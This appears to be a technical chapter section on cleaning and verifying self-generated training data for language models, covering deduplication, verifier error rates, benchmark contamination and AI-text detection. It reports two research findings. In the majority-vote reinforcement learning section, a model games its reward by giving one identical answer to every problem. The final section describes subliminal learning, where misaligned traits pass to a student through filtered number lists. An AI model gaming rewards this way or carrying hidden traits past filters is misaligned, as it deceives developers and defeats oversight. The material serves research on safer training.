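A program first checks the output's format, testing whether the answer is in the expected place, whether code can be parsed and whether the text ends properly or breaks off at the length limit. These checks don't detect errors in well-formed output. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes format checks in a set of tools that let a language model train smaller models on its own. Its data tools compare samples with the format of the target test and remove garbled text, duplicates and possible leaks from the test. Without the data tools, the share of training actions that failed rose from 7.2% to 12.7%, and the average score of the trained Qwen3-4B models fell from 32.6 to 29.1. The tools also helped with choosing and writing data, so cleaning may account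 for only part of the difference.

The next stage removes duplicates, which would otherwise give some samples extra weight. To remove exact duplicates, a program computes a short fingerprint of each text and keeps one text per fingerprint. Changing a single word changes the fingerprint, so developers also look for near-duplicates, often with a technique called MinHash.

MinHash treats a text as a set of short overlapping word sequences, such as all its three-word sequences. The similarity J of two texts is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Computing J directly for every pair is impractical, since a million texts form about 500 billion pairs. Instead, a hash function assigns a pseudo-random number to every sequence, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every sequence in the two texts is equally likely to have the smallest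 number. The two texts' minimums match exactly when the sequence with the smallest number occurs in both, so they match with probability J.

The program repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions, and the share of matches estimates J. To avoid comparing all pairs, it divides the 100 numbers into 20 groups of five and compares only texts that agree on at least one whole group. The probability of this is

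1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰,

which is 99.96% for J = 0.8, 47% for J = 0.5 and 5% for J = 0.3. Very similar texts are therefore almost certain to be compared, and most unrelated pairs never are.

MinHash measures shared wording, so it misses repeated ideas. "Anna has 5 apples and buys 3 more" and "Ben has 7 pears and buys 2 more" share no three-word sequence, although they are the same exercise. Language models produce many such variations, and finding them requires comparing meaning or solution steps.

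The next step is quality scoring, in which a classifier or a language model rates each text for clarity, usefulness or resemblance to good human writing. These scores often miss false statements in fluent prose, and a model tends to rate its own output too highly. In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models scored their own solutions from 1 to 10, and every model's most common score was 10. Scoring by perplexity takes less compute, but selecting OLMo-2's text this way only undid a small loss.

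A verifier then checks whether the answers are correct. As in STaR, it usually compares only final answers, so some faulty reasoning stays in the data.

Developers balance topics and difficulty last, because every earlier filter changes the mixture. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on handwritten digits it had generated, keeping the best-scoring 10% of the images of each digit. Otherwise, the digits that are easiest to draw would have dominated the training set. Balancing needs reliable labels for topic and difficulty, and it can't restore a kind of problem if no samples of it passed the earlier stages.

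### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ in which errors they make, what they cost and where they can be used.

| Verifier | Typical errors | Cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Almost never accepts an invalid proof, but does not check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem | Checking is cheap; translating problems into formal language is not | Formal mathematics and formally specified software |
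| Unit tests | Accept programs that fail on untested inputs; faulty tests reject good programs | Running each program, and writing the tests | Code with clearly specified behaviour |
| Answer matching | Accepts lucky guesses and bad reasoning; rejects correct answers in an unexpected form | Very low once an answer key exists | Questions with a short, known answer |
| Majority vote | Accepts mistakes that most attempts share | Many attempts per question, but no answer key | Questions with a short answer |
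| Trained grader | Repeats errors in its training labels; the generator can learn to exploit its weaknesses | Labelled data, then one model run per sample | Almost any text |
| Self-grading | Often accepts the generator's own misconceptions | One more model run per sample | Almost any text, with very uneven results |

Only the proof checker has an error rate close to zero regardless of the problem. Unit tests are less reliable when they cover less of a program's behaviour, and answer matching is less reliable when the answer is easy to guess. Graders can work well on ordinary text but badly on text that differs from their training examples. Developers therefore have to measure the error rate on the samples they want to filter.

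### The effect of the base rate

The cleanliness of the accepted data depends on both the verifier's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of samples that are correct before filtering. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If half the samples are correct before filtering, 95% of the accepted samples will be correct, but if only 1% are correct before filtering, that figure drops to about 16%.

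A verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones can still produce a training set that consists mostly of errors if the model rarely solves the problems. If 20% of 10,000 samples are correct, the verifier accepts 1,900 of the 2,000 correct answers and 400 of the 8,000 wrong ones, so about 83% of the accepted set is correct. If only 1% are correct, as on harder problems, it accepts 95 of the 100 correct answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about 16% of the accepted set is correct.

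In general, if the verifier accepts a share φ of correct answers and a share ψ of wrong ones, then

(correct : wrong) after filtering = (correct : wrong) before filtering × φ/ψ.

Here φ/ψ is 19. A second verifier with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 19 again and raise the correct share in the harder case from 16% to about 78%, if its errors were independent of the first verifier's. Two verifiers trained on similar data will often accept the same wrong answers, which makes the second check much less useful.

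The ratio φ/ψ also appears in a theoretical result by Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They analysed a simple classifier that learns from unlimited generated examples with one of two possible labels. Training succeeds if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

1/(1 + ψ/φ),

and fails completely above it. Without a filter, the limit is 50%. With the verifier in the example, it is 95%, the point at which exactly half of the accepted labels are wrong.

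This sharp limit depends on having only two labels. Every error on a given example then produces the same wrong label, and once wrong labels are in the majority, the classifier learns the opposite of the truth. When a question has many possible answers, the errors may be spread among them, so the correct answer can still be the most common even if it makes up less than half of the accepted set. But if the errors are systematic, one wrong answer can outnumber the right one.

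### The generation-verification gap

Self-grading can only help if a model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues measure this as the generation-verification gap,

gap = accuracy of the answers that pass the filter − accuracy of all answers.

The verifier in the example above has a gap of 63 percentage points at a base rate of 20%. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement still possible.

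The experiments used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and graded each answer once. In one method, the grade was the probability the model gave the word "Correct". In other methods, the model reasoned before grading each answer, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all methods, even though they solved some of the problems. Medium and large models consistently gained when they reasoned before grading. With the method that gave the most consistent results, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. The results on two other tasks were less intuitive, as the figures for Qwen2 show (all in percent or percentage points).

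| Model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, but only the largest models gained from checking their solutions, since a check only helps a model that can carry it out. For trivia, Song and colleagues expected almost no gap between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to give them, because recognising the right answer seems to require the same fact as giving it.

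Davidson and colleagues, however, found a gap between giving and recognising facts. The two results are compatible, because in the later experiments the gap appeared mainly for facts with an intermediate amount of training data. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash answered questions about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, they could neither give nor recognise the least documented facts, and could do both for the best documented ones. Davidson and colleagues also supplied the correct answer for the models to judge, whereas in self-training the model has to generate it at least once before a filter can keep it.

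Self-grading can also fail when facts change. Davidson and colleagues trained models on one answer and later on a replacement. The models then gave the new answer but often accepted both as correct. Filtering by self-grading could therefore let outdated statements through if the data include text from an earlier version of the model.

Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds of generating, grading and training with Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. On grade-school word problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for all sizes. In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than the filter could explain because they had learned to put answers in the required format, which would have looked like better reasoning from the benchmark score alone.

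Using a different model as the verifier can enlarge the gap. The gap grew with the verifier's pretraining compute and shrank with the generator's, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to detect. Combining checks also helped. Two grading methods improved Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy by 5.3 and 2.8 points when used separately, and by 7.7 points when an answer had to pass both. Different methods' verdicts were only weakly correlated, so a second check removed errors the first missed.

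### Verification and the benefit of more data

Feng and colleagues used a small network that estimates the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices to test how many correct answers a filter can recover from a model's output. They trained the network on 200,000 examples and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true solution. When the network produced only its most likely answer, it was correct for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was correct for 60.4%. But the candidate with the highest probability was correct for only 19.2%, so the network's own probabilities were not enough to identify many of the good answers.

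They then trained new networks on generated answers. Without a filter, even 10 million examples, 50 times the original number, produced a network worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Feng and colleagues also tested weaker verifiers that accepted some wrong answers at random. With 10 million examples, the new network began to beat the generator when the verifier let through a little over half of the wrong answers. That works out to raising the correct share of the data from 20% to only about 32%.

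This result is encouraging for imperfect verifiers, but it also shows that the two-label formula doesn't apply exactly here, since the formula predicts failure when two thirds of the accepted labels are wrong. Many of these "wrong" examples were probably useful, because an eigenvalue estimate just outside the 1% tolerance is still nearly right.

In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on 12.5% of a collection of news articles with human summaries. They then had the model summarise all the articles and kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Training on this selection gave better results than training on the whole human data set. The filter used all the human summaries, so the model received information from them even though it never trained directly on most of them.

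Keeping only the summaries with the highest probability under Llama-2 itself also produced a model better than the generator. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the model received new articles as prompts. Selection by Llama-3, a stronger summariser, worked about as well as random selection, so a model that writes well isn't necessarily good at selecting from another model's text. Feng and colleagues found that estimates of φ and ψ, adapted to similarity scores, predicted the results much better than the verifier's strength did.

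### Repeated rounds with an imperfect verifier

A verifier with a consistent bias can help at first and do harm later. Yi and colleagues show this for linear regression, where a verifier accepts examples that lie close enough to its own estimate. Suppose the true value is 11, the model's estimate is 8 and the verifier's is 12. The model generates values around 8, and the verifier rejects mostly the low ones because they are furthest from 12. The accepted values average more than 8, so the next model, which is trained on them, has a higher estimate. Over repeated rounds, the error shrinks from 3 to 0 as the estimate rises to 11, then grows towards 1 as the estimate continues towards 12.

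In each round, the model's expected distance from the verifier's estimate shrinks by at least a constant factor, apart from random error. If the number of accepted samples grows without limit, the random error disappears and the model ends up exactly at the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the end point. The model reaches the true value only if the verifier is unbiased, and even then it takes repeated rounds.

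Yi and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images and a verifier on 60,000. Over 40 rounds, the generated images improved quickly and then levelled off. The best generator scored 21.2 on FID, a measure of the difference between generated and real images (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for one trained directly on the 60,000 images. The generator had apparently gained most of the information in the larger set through the verifier's decisions about which images to keep. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. In a test with news summaries, a 135-million-parameter language model also improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while the same model without a filter hardly changed.

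The amount of data per round also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that models trained on a constant amount of reward-filtered data per round improved at first and then got worse. Increasing the amount each round gave smoother, mostly upward results, although some runs still declined after very extensive fine-tuning.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study what can still go wrong when the verifier is unbiased. In their regression model, the verifier accepts an answer if it is within a tolerance δ of the truth. The generator adds random noise of size σ to its answers, much as a language model does when sampling at a higher temperature.

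A moderate amount of noise turns out to be useful. With almost no noise, the only accepted answers are those that were nearly right anyway, so they do little to correct the model. With more noise, some answers land close to the truth by chance, and training on these pulls the model towards it. If the noise is larger than both the tolerance and the model's typical error, and all parameters can change, the part of the error inherited from the original model is proportional to

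(δ/σ)⁴.

Halving the tolerance then cuts this part to a sixteenth of its size. Too much noise makes the result worse again, because the verifier rejects most answers and leaves too few for a precise estimate.

A stricter verifier can also do harm when training changes only some of the parameters. Errors in the frozen parameters distort every accepted example, and a strict filter leaves fewer examples to average the distortion out. If training changes s of d parameters and the original model learned from n real examples, the two effects on the variance balance at a tolerance of roughly √((d − s)/n) times the noise in the real data. With 20 parameters, half of them frozen, and 2,000 real examples, this is about 0.07 times the noise. Tightening the filter below this tolerance usually does more harm than good.

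When Sheen and Zhou repeat the process with all parameters free, a sufficiently strict verifier shrinks the inherited error by a constant factor each round. This differs from Yi and colleagues' result because the verifier here has no bias. Neither analysis gives numerical settings for language models, but both show why a filter's acceptance rate is a poor measure of its value.

### Majority voting and false agreement

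A majority vote can label problems without an answer key. The model solves each problem many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. This works when correct attempts agree and mistakes differ. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used this method for reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). The model made 32 attempts per problem, and each attempt received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the majority and 0 otherwise.

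At first this worked almost as well as training with real answers. At its peak, it roughly doubled the base model's accuracy on competition problems outside the training set. On two of the three training sets, its peak matched that of reinforcement learning with real answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the final performance of training with real answers.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed while the reward rose sharply. At 16 problems per step, the decline began before the model had gone through the whole set once. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which earned the maximum reward because all 32 answers agreed.

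The reward depends only on agreement among the model's attempts. If 60% of them give 42 and 40% give 48, training makes 42 more likely, even if 48 is correct. Early in training, the majority is right often enough for this to help. Later, the model can raise its reward more easily by giving the same answer to every problem than by solving difficult ones.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

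- **Early stopping.** They held back 1% of DAPO with real answers and stopped when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small amount of outside information was enough to keep most of the gain.
- **Fixed labels.** They took the majority answers from the base model once, before training, and did not update them. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. The model could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels.
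- **Easier problems.** They trained on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either with real answers or by how often the base model agreed with itself. Accuracy did not collapse even after three passes through the data.

Fixed labels can still be wrong, and the model will learn these errors. Choosing problems with strong agreement reduces the number of errors but also removes the problems the model has the most to learn from.

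### Loss of variety through filtering

Filtering with even a perfect verifier shifts the training data toward easy problems. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 80% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. If it makes the same number of attempts at each, 94% of the accepted answers belong to the easy problems. A developer can reduce this imbalance by keeping at most one correct answer per problem. But with 16 attempts at each, the model finds a correct answer for only 56% of the hard problems, so almost half of them still drop out. More attempts would recover some of these but would also produce many more rejected samples.

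The variety of answers to a single problem can also shrink. Song and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Over repeated rounds of self-training, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. The models became more reliable on their first attempts, but some correct answers that had occasionally appeared no longer did. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If its success rate falls to 0.5%, that chance falls to 27%. Song and colleagues suspect that the models' grading of their own answers rejected rare correct ones and allowed the models to converge on wrong ones.

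The same imbalance can affect whole skills. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, estimated which skills Llama-3-8B-Instruct had mastered before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. Skills that were already strong, such as handling money and data, improved, while weak ones, including algebra and scheduling, got worse. An average score can hide this because the gains and losses partly cancel.

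Their method, KITE, tries to correct the imbalance in two stages. First, it uses a statistical model from educational testing to infer the weak skills from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The language model then writes new questions about these skills. To make the questions less predictable, KITE raises the probability of lower-ranked tokens by multiplying each token's probability by a power of its rank.

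In the second stage, the model answers each new question several times, and KITE measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to the more probable answers. KITE keeps questions with a moderate level of disagreement, because full agreement probably means that the question is too easy or the model is consistently wrong, while wide disagreement may mean that the question is too hard. GPT-5-mini, an external model from OpenAI, then checks and standardises the answers.

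Luo and colleagues ran five rounds with five models. In each round, they added the new data to the old and retrained the original model on all of it. The scores are averages over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Self-Instruct is an older method in which a model writes new tasks from a few examples.

| Model | Start | Human data only | Self-Instruct | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
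| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

Compared with training on the human data alone, adding Self-Instruct data lowered scores for every model, while KITE raised them slightly, by 0.7 to 1.0 points. On some individual tests, KITE's gain was within the variation between runs. In a longer experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scores rose through nine rounds, with smaller gains towards the end.

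Targeting weak skills accounted for most of the benefit. Without it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 43.2, slightly below its starting score. Leaving out the change to token probabilities lowered the average by only 0.3 points. Because GPT-5-mini corrected the answers, part of KITE's gain may come from distillation, although GPT-5-mini also corrected answers for the competing synthetic-data methods. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the skill diagnosis after training with KITE, so it is unclear from the higher averages whether the weakest skills improved.

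## What contaminates self-generated data, and how much can be detected?

A generated sample can pass every correctness check and still contaminate a self-training run. It may repeat a question from the test that measures the run's progress, or imitate model-written text that the developers mistook for human writing. It can also transmit a trait of the model that generated it, even when its content is unrelated to that trait.

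### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark questions circulate on the web, often with their answers, so they end up in pretraining data. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, traced a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions to an educational website that also gave answers and explanations. The website's text was in a corpus used to pretrain OLMo-2. A model that has memorised such questions can reproduce or reword them when it generates training data. Training on this data then strengthens the memorisation, and the benchmark score rises even if the model is no better at new questions.

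A correctness filter increases the share of memorised test questions in self-generated data. Suppose that 1% of the generated problems are memorised test questions, and that the model answers 95% of these correctly but only 20% of the rest. Memorised questions then make up 4.6% of the accepted samples. Quality filters can have a similar effect. Godey and colleagues found that the classifiers developers use to select good web text tend to give leaked benchmark questions very high scores.

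The usual defence is n-gram matching, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. A program strips the punctuation from each test question, lists every run of, say, 13 words, and flags any training document that contains one. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used this method to compare 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks with samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample. The study then trained on text without the overlap and recalculated the scores without the matching questions.

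Like MinHash, the method finds copies but misses rewordings, as in this pair:

- "A baker puts 12 rolls in each bag and fills 15 bags before noon. How many rolls has she packed?"
- "Before lunch, a bakery worker fills 15 bags with a dozen rolls apiece. What is the total number of rolls?"

Anyone who has learned the answer to one version also knows the answer to the other. But the longest run of words they share is "fills 15 bags", so a filter that looks for 13 or even 8 matching words in a row would miss the second version. A filter for three-word runs would catch it, but would also remove a large amount of unrelated text. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that solution fragments, discussions of a question and synthetic data can also lead a model to the answer after the original question has been removed.

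### How common reworded test questions are

In 2023, Yang and colleagues reworded questions from MMLU and a set of grade-school word problems. The reworded questions got past the standard filters, and training models of up to 13 billion parameters on them raised scores on the originals.

A more recent audit, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), covers much more text. It searched the training data of Olmo 3, OLMo-2's successor, for items that teach the solution to a test question in different words. The search covered all the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. One match was a documented function that flattens a nested list by calling itself. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, includes an exercise with the same task, but the exercise's reference solution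 uses a stack and shares almost no code with the function.

To find such pairs, they used a model that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning. A language model then judged the closest candidates for each test question.

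Every MBPP exercise had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The CodeForces figure could be inflated by false positives. If a judge wrongly accepts just 1% of unrelated candidates and checks 100 of them per problem, it will report a duplicate for 63% of problems. In a manual check, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5%, although a second, stronger model then re-examined the accepted pairs. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far more than false positives can explain.

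Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the confirmed pairs. The figures are the percentages that each filter removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 13-word runs, as for GPT-3 | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| 50-character runs, as for GPT-4 | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| Olmo 3's own filters | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filters | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| All tested filters together | 10.87 | 0.57 |

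Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, until its developers corrected the error.

### What leaked questions do to a score

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a benchmark of long stories that require reasoning, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the unseen half rose from 66.0% to 87.3% after training on exact copies of the first half, and to between 86.0% and 87.9% after training on rewritten versions. Accuracy barely changed after training on similar text that did not duplicate any question. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed about the same, which suggests the model had learned little beyond how to do well on MuSR.

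This evidence has two weaknesses. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement. And Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning in the training examples, so part of the gain is probably distillation. Results also differed on the other benchmarks. Training on reworded logic puzzles brought no benefit. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the ability gained there carried over to other problems.

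A second experiment used a more realistic dose. Since 40% of the top 0.1% of matches for an MBPP exercise were duplicates, about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on rewritten MuSR questions at the same rate per question, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples in total. Accuracy on unseen MuSR questions ended 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after training on ordinary examples alone, though for Olmo 3 this was partly because training on ordinary examples lowered accuracy. The dose is also high for most benchmarks, because MBPP consists of basic exercises that many web pages repeat, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR.

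Godey and colleagues deliberately contaminated their French-English models by continuing to train them on mixtures of ordinary text and benchmark test sets. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.2% over 12 tests and scored 62.1% on MMLU, compared with 57.0% and 43.4% for the version without the test sets. It matched Qwen-2-7B, an ordinary model of similar size, only once test questions made up 16% of the mixture. With larger shares, the model saw the questions several hundred times and still did not answer all of them correctly. Godey and colleagues think the ordinary text prevented complete memorisation. When test questions made up more than 75% of the mixture, the model memorised them, but its scores collapsed if the prompt's format differed even slightly from the training data.

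New benchmarks do not always reveal that a model was trained on test data. On CareQA, a medical test that was not in the mixture, the model scored 56.3% with contamination and 39.4% without. On three other new tests, contamination changed its score by no more than 1.5 points. Its writing got worse, however. As the share of test data rose to 50%, a language model's ratings of its story continuations fell by about half a point each for coherence, style and originality, while the grammar rating stayed about the same.

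Leakage this heavy is unlikely to happen by accident. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, OLMo-2's 1-billion-parameter model scored 76.7% on how-to questions whose text Godey and colleagues found in its training data, and 72.4% on all how-to questions. Most other models also scored 1 to 3 points higher on those same questions than on the full how-to set, so the leak probably accounts for only part of OLMo-2's 4.3-point difference.

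### Auditing a model's own text for leaks

Developers can apply the embedding method to model-generated text, as Alemohammad and colleagues did when they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on unprompted text. They first removed every sample that shared an 8-word run with a test question. Then they computed each remaining sample's similarity to every test question and counted the sample as unrelated to the test if its highest similarity was below 0.35.

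They split the most randomly sampled text at this value and trained a separate model on each part. The text resembling the word problems helped no more than the rest.

The cut-off is strict, since Spiesberger and colleagues found hardly any duplicates at the lower end of the similarity scores they examined, and duplicate rates of 60% to 85% only above 0.8. The comparison therefore suggests that leaks in the generated text are unlikely to explain the improvement in mathematics. It can't rule out older leaks, because if Qwen memorised the test questions in pretraining, training on unrelated text might still make it better at retrieving them.

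The audit takes a manageable amount of compute. Embedding 260 gigabytes took Spiesberger and colleagues about two days on eight H100 graphics processors, or 384 processor-hours. At the same speed, a billion generated tokens (4 or 5 gigabytes) would take about 7 processor-hours. Judging 100 candidates for each of 1,000 test questions would add 100,000 calls to a language model. The HumanEval result suggests that deleting all duplicates would reduce the model's ability, because some of them are useful exercises.

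Developers can instead leave the training data unchanged and improve the test. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting the model's score on a second benchmark from the same field, one where it already scores well above chance. If only the first score rises, the improvement is probably narrow. New questions give stronger evidence, but people have to keep writing them.

### Model-written text in human corpora

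Keeping human text in the training set limits the damage from repeated self-training, but developers have to know which text is human, and this is getting harder on the web. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many pretraining corpora draw on. In the sample from July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

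The second figure is based on a small and selective group of pages, because only 10% to 15% of pages state a publication date in their code. Pew Research Center, which carried out the study, cites an analysis of Internet Archive data that also found 35% for newly published websites. Both figures include human text that a model has edited.

The share also varies by type of site. In the first half of 2026, it was 9.4% for .com addresses, 4.6% for .org, and about 1% for .edu and .gov (five of 669 pages for .gov). The detector flagged about 1% of all pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so these few cases may well be errors.

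If the model-written pages have a consistent error in common, Dohmatob and colleagues' formula puts the lasting squared error at 1% of its maximum when those pages make up 10% of the corpus, and at about 12% when they make up 35%. A corpus of recent pages could therefore carry over much more of the error than a corpus of pages of all ages.

### How detectors work and how often they fail

Most detectors rely on the tendency of model-written text to consist of words to which other language models also assign high probability. A detector can measure this by running the text through a reference model. Some human text, such as a standard contract clause, is just as predictable, so better methods add a comparison. DetectGPT makes small changes to the text. Changes to model-written text usually make it less probable, because the original was already near a peak in probability, while changes to human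 text can raise or lower its probability. Binoculars compares the text's perplexity under two closely related models to correct for how predictable the subject is.

Other detectors are neural networks trained on examples of human-written and model-written text to tell the two apart. Pew Research Center used one of these, an open model from the company Pangram that gives each page a score between 0 and 1. Pew counted a score of 0.2 or more as a meaningful sign of AI authorship.

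To check the results, Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial detector. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages. But most pages are written by humans, so two detectors that rarely flag a page will agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both detectors flagged equally many pages, each did not flag more than a third of the pages the other flagged. The estimated total can still be nearly right because errors in both directions partly cancel, but that doesn't help a developer who wants to delete individual pages.

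Rewording makes detection harder. When a person or another model replaces likely words with less likely ones, the text becomes less predictable to the reference model and looks more human. Sampling at a higher temperature can have the same effect. A detector that learns from examples may recognise reworded text if it was trained on some, but its error rate on ordinary web pages is weak evidence of how well it does this. Text from self-training runs that rewrite human documents is awkward to classify, because its facts come from a person and its wording from a model.

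Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose judging a whole collection of documents at once, so that errors on single documents average out. Some signs are useful only at this scale. Em dashes, for instance, have become about twice as common on the web since early 2023, which says almost nothing about any one page. *SynthSentry* measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about the probability of the text. It combines these three numbers, f, into a distance from human text,

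s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where μ is their average in a sample of human text and Σ describes how they vary together. The matrix Σ prevents two measures that usually rise and fall together from counting double.

The evidence for this method is very limited. The combined score ranked collections by their degree of contamination no better than vocabulary alone did. But the contamination in that test consisted entirely of crude, repetitive templates that Myakala and colleagues wrote by hand, not text generated by a model. The tests that did use text generated by small models each compared only 12 human and 12 generated documents.

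The experiments are more informative about false alarms. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of human text, the first version flagged 21% of encyclopaedic, legal and clinical documents. Setting the threshold on a separate set of human documents reduced this to about 4% in all three fields. These documents came from templates, so real contracts or medical notes may give different results.

False alarms matter because most of the text is human-written. Suppose that 10% of a corpus is model-written and that a detector finds 90% of that portion. If the detector also flags 1% of the human text, 9% of what it removes is human. If it flags 21% of the human text, more than two thirds of what it removes is human. Much of that human text comes from specialised fields where a model has little other material to learn from.

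*SynthSentry* also needs a lot of computing time. On one processor core, its three language models take between 3,700 and 7,000 hours per billion tokens. Using them only on doubtful cases cuts this by about 62%. A graphics processor would also reduce the time considerably, but Myakala and colleagues did not have one. In a small test with eight invented facts, they also removed increasing amounts of the most suspicious text. The contamination had done little or no harm before any text was removed, and removing too much deleted some of the facts.

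Developers can best keep track of text they generate themselves by labeling it when they generate it, which takes almost no effort. They can also add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that a program can detect later, although rewording weakens it. For web text, they can use archives from before November 2022, which contain very little model-written text but don't cover later events. For newer material, they have to either pay for sources whose authors they can identify or accept some contamination.

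### Traits that the content does not show

A filter can remove only what it detects. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, and in *Nature* in April 2026, that a model can pass on a preference through data containing no mention of it, an effect they call subliminal learning.

In the main experiment, a prompt tells the teacher model that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of numbers such as "378, 232, 489". A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before this training.

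Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using open models and 10,000 number lists per animal. When the teacher preferred wolves, the share of answers mentioning a wolf from the student, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with the model's standard prompt. The share reached 97.9% with a prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT.

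The traits can be harmful. Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the published study describes students trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher, meaning one that had learned to behave harmfully. The students also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model. According to the summary, the mechanism is unclear, and most of the tested traits were simple, such as favourite animals and trees.

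A short calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters. Let the student have parameters θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gave it a new trait. On an input x, their outputs differ by approximately J(x)Δ, where J(x) describes how the network's outputs respond to each parameter. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes its parameters by

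η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap of this step with Δ is η |J(x)Δ|², which is never negative. Whatever the input, the step moves the student towards the teacher's parameters or leaves the distance unchanged, and it can bring the trait along. If the student started from different parameters, its J(x) would be different and this argument would no longer apply.

The calculation applies to teachers that acquired a trait through training. A preference that comes from a prompt doesn't change the teacher's parameters, so the animal experiments need a further explanation. The calculation also doesn't predict how much of a trait a student will learn.

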